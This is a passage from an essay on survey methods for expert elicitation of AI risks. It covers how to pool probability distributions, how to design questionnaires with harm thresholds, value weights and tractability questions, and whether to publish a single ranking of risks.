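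A related mistake is to average people's best guesses and ignore their uncertainty. Cooke and colleagues describe a question about how many of 11,277 samples of raw ground beef tested positive for salmonella. The average of 48 experts' middle estimates was 533, and the true number was 200. Combining the experts' whole probability distributions and then taking the middle of the result gave a figure close to 200. Across 570 test questions, the error from averaging middle estimates was typically 1.46 times the error from combining whole distributions with experts weighted equally, and 1.65 times the error with experts weighted by performance.

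Averaging the ends of people's ranges is even worse. If one expert is 90% sure that a number lies between 0 and 1, and another is 90% sure that it lies between 10 and 11, averaging the ends gives a range from 5 to 6, which both experts think is unlikely. For an AI risk, organisers can avoid this by averaging the experts' probabilities at each harm threshold. If one expert expects about 100 deaths and another expects ten million, the combined estimate includes both possibilities.

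An average can still hide disagreement among experts. Ten experts who all say 10% have the same average as five who say 0% and five who say 20%. In the second case, it might be worth paying for research to find out which half is right before spending much on safeguards.

### A questionnaire for a risk portfolio

The evidence on these methods and the wording and scale effects described in earlier sections suggest a questionnaire like the one below. Some steps have experimental support, but nobody has tested the whole procedure on AI risks.

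| Step | Support |
|---|---|
| Fix the period, the harm thresholds and what counts as harm from AI | Partly tested: wording changes answers, and clearing up misunderstandings improved forecasts about the reef |
| Ask each expert for a full distribution of harm | Tested for quantities that researchers could check, but not for catastrophes |
| Let experts discuss their answers and revise them privately | Tested for the same kinds of quantities |
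| Ask for value weights separately from probabilities | Reasoned |
| Ask about current effort and tractability separately | Reasoned |
| Vary the order of questions at random | Reasoned: it would reveal order effects, whose size is unknown |
| Report disagreement as well as averages | Reasoned |

A likelihood question might be: "What is the probability that, from 2027 to 2036, cyberattacks using AI cause at least 100 deaths that would not have happened without AI?" Experts would then answer the same question for 10,000, one million and 100 million deaths, and a separate set of questions would cover financial losses. Survey software can flag answers that assign a higher probability to a higher threshold. Experts should also estimate how many people would die if harm reached the top level, because that level has no upper limit and the analyst would otherwise have to invent the number that may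 matter most for expected deaths.

Organisers should try the questions on a few experts first. Saeri and colleagues asked six people to think aloud while they answered. They learned that their threshold for catastrophic financial loss, $10 billion, was too low, because some existing risks cause more damage than that each year. They raised it to $100 billion before the main survey.

The next questions are about values, such as how many deaths would be as bad as the permanent loss of elected government in a country of 50 million people. AI experts have no special authority on these questions, so organisers could also put them to the public or elected officials. They could then calculate the portfolio with several sets of weights. If a risk gets a large budget under all of them, the government doesn't need to settle the moral disagreement before acting on that risk.

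Researchers should measure current effort by collecting budgets and staff numbers themselves, and ask experts only to fill gaps. A tractability question could then state the figure: "The world spends about $20 million a year on reducing this risk. If it spent $40 million a year instead, what would each of your probabilities become?" The answer would show how tractable the expert thinks the risk is, and also asking about a tenfold increase would show how quickly the expert thinks returns diminish. Saeri and colleagues gave no budget for their "cost-effective" safeguards because they worried that a figure such as a share of national income would influence experts without meaning much to them. Stating the current amount and doubling it may reduce that problem, though it could still influence the answers.

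Experts should also name the measures they have in mind and any other risks those measures would reduce. They should estimate the chance that at least one of the listed catastrophes happens. If 18 risks each had a 10% chance and were independent, the chance of at least one would be 85%. If they were different descriptions of the same event, it would be 10%. Saeri and colleagues warn against inferring this chance from their results, because they didn't ask about it and the outcomes are probably correlated. Without this estimate, a portfolio could count the same deaths under several headings.

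Doing all this for 24 risks would be exhausting, so each expert could answer for about four, including two that are the same for everyone. Answers on the shared risks would show whether specialists on weapons, for example, generally give higher probabilities than specialists on privacy. To test for order effects, half the experts in each field would see the value questions first.

Researchers could then calculate a portfolio from each expert's answers before averaging. They might report that the average budget for C is $91 million, that half the experts' budgets for it fall between $20 million and $150 million, and that most of the variation comes from different views on tractability. A government would then know to investigate the disagreement about tractability.

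### Should researchers still publish one ranking?

A single ranking hides the choices that produced it, including the harm threshold, the value weights and the averaging method. It also gives neighbouring risks different positions even when the data can't separate them. Readers may then conclude that they should fund work on the first risk and ignore the 20th, even though a small budget for the 20th might do more good than adding the same amount to the first.

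Decision-makers can reasonably reply that they need a ranking anyway. A minister can't study 24 probability curves before every meeting. Saeri and colleagues cite the AI risk framework of NIST, the US standards institute, on organisations' need to set priorities because their resources are limited. If researchers publish no ranking, someone who knows the data less well will probably make one from the first chart in the report. Some choices also can't be divided. A parliamentary committee with time for one hearing has to choose one subject, and it can't make that choice from a budget split.

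These are good reasons to publish a ranking for a particular decision, such as "where the next $10 million would prevent the most deaths". Researchers can group risks that they can't rank against each other, and report how often each risk comes first under different experts' answers or value weights. They should also warn readers against using the list for another purpose. For example, a severe risk that money can hardly reduce would rank near the bottom of a spending list, but Saeri and colleagues suggest that such a risk might call for restrictions on AI systems or a pause in development.
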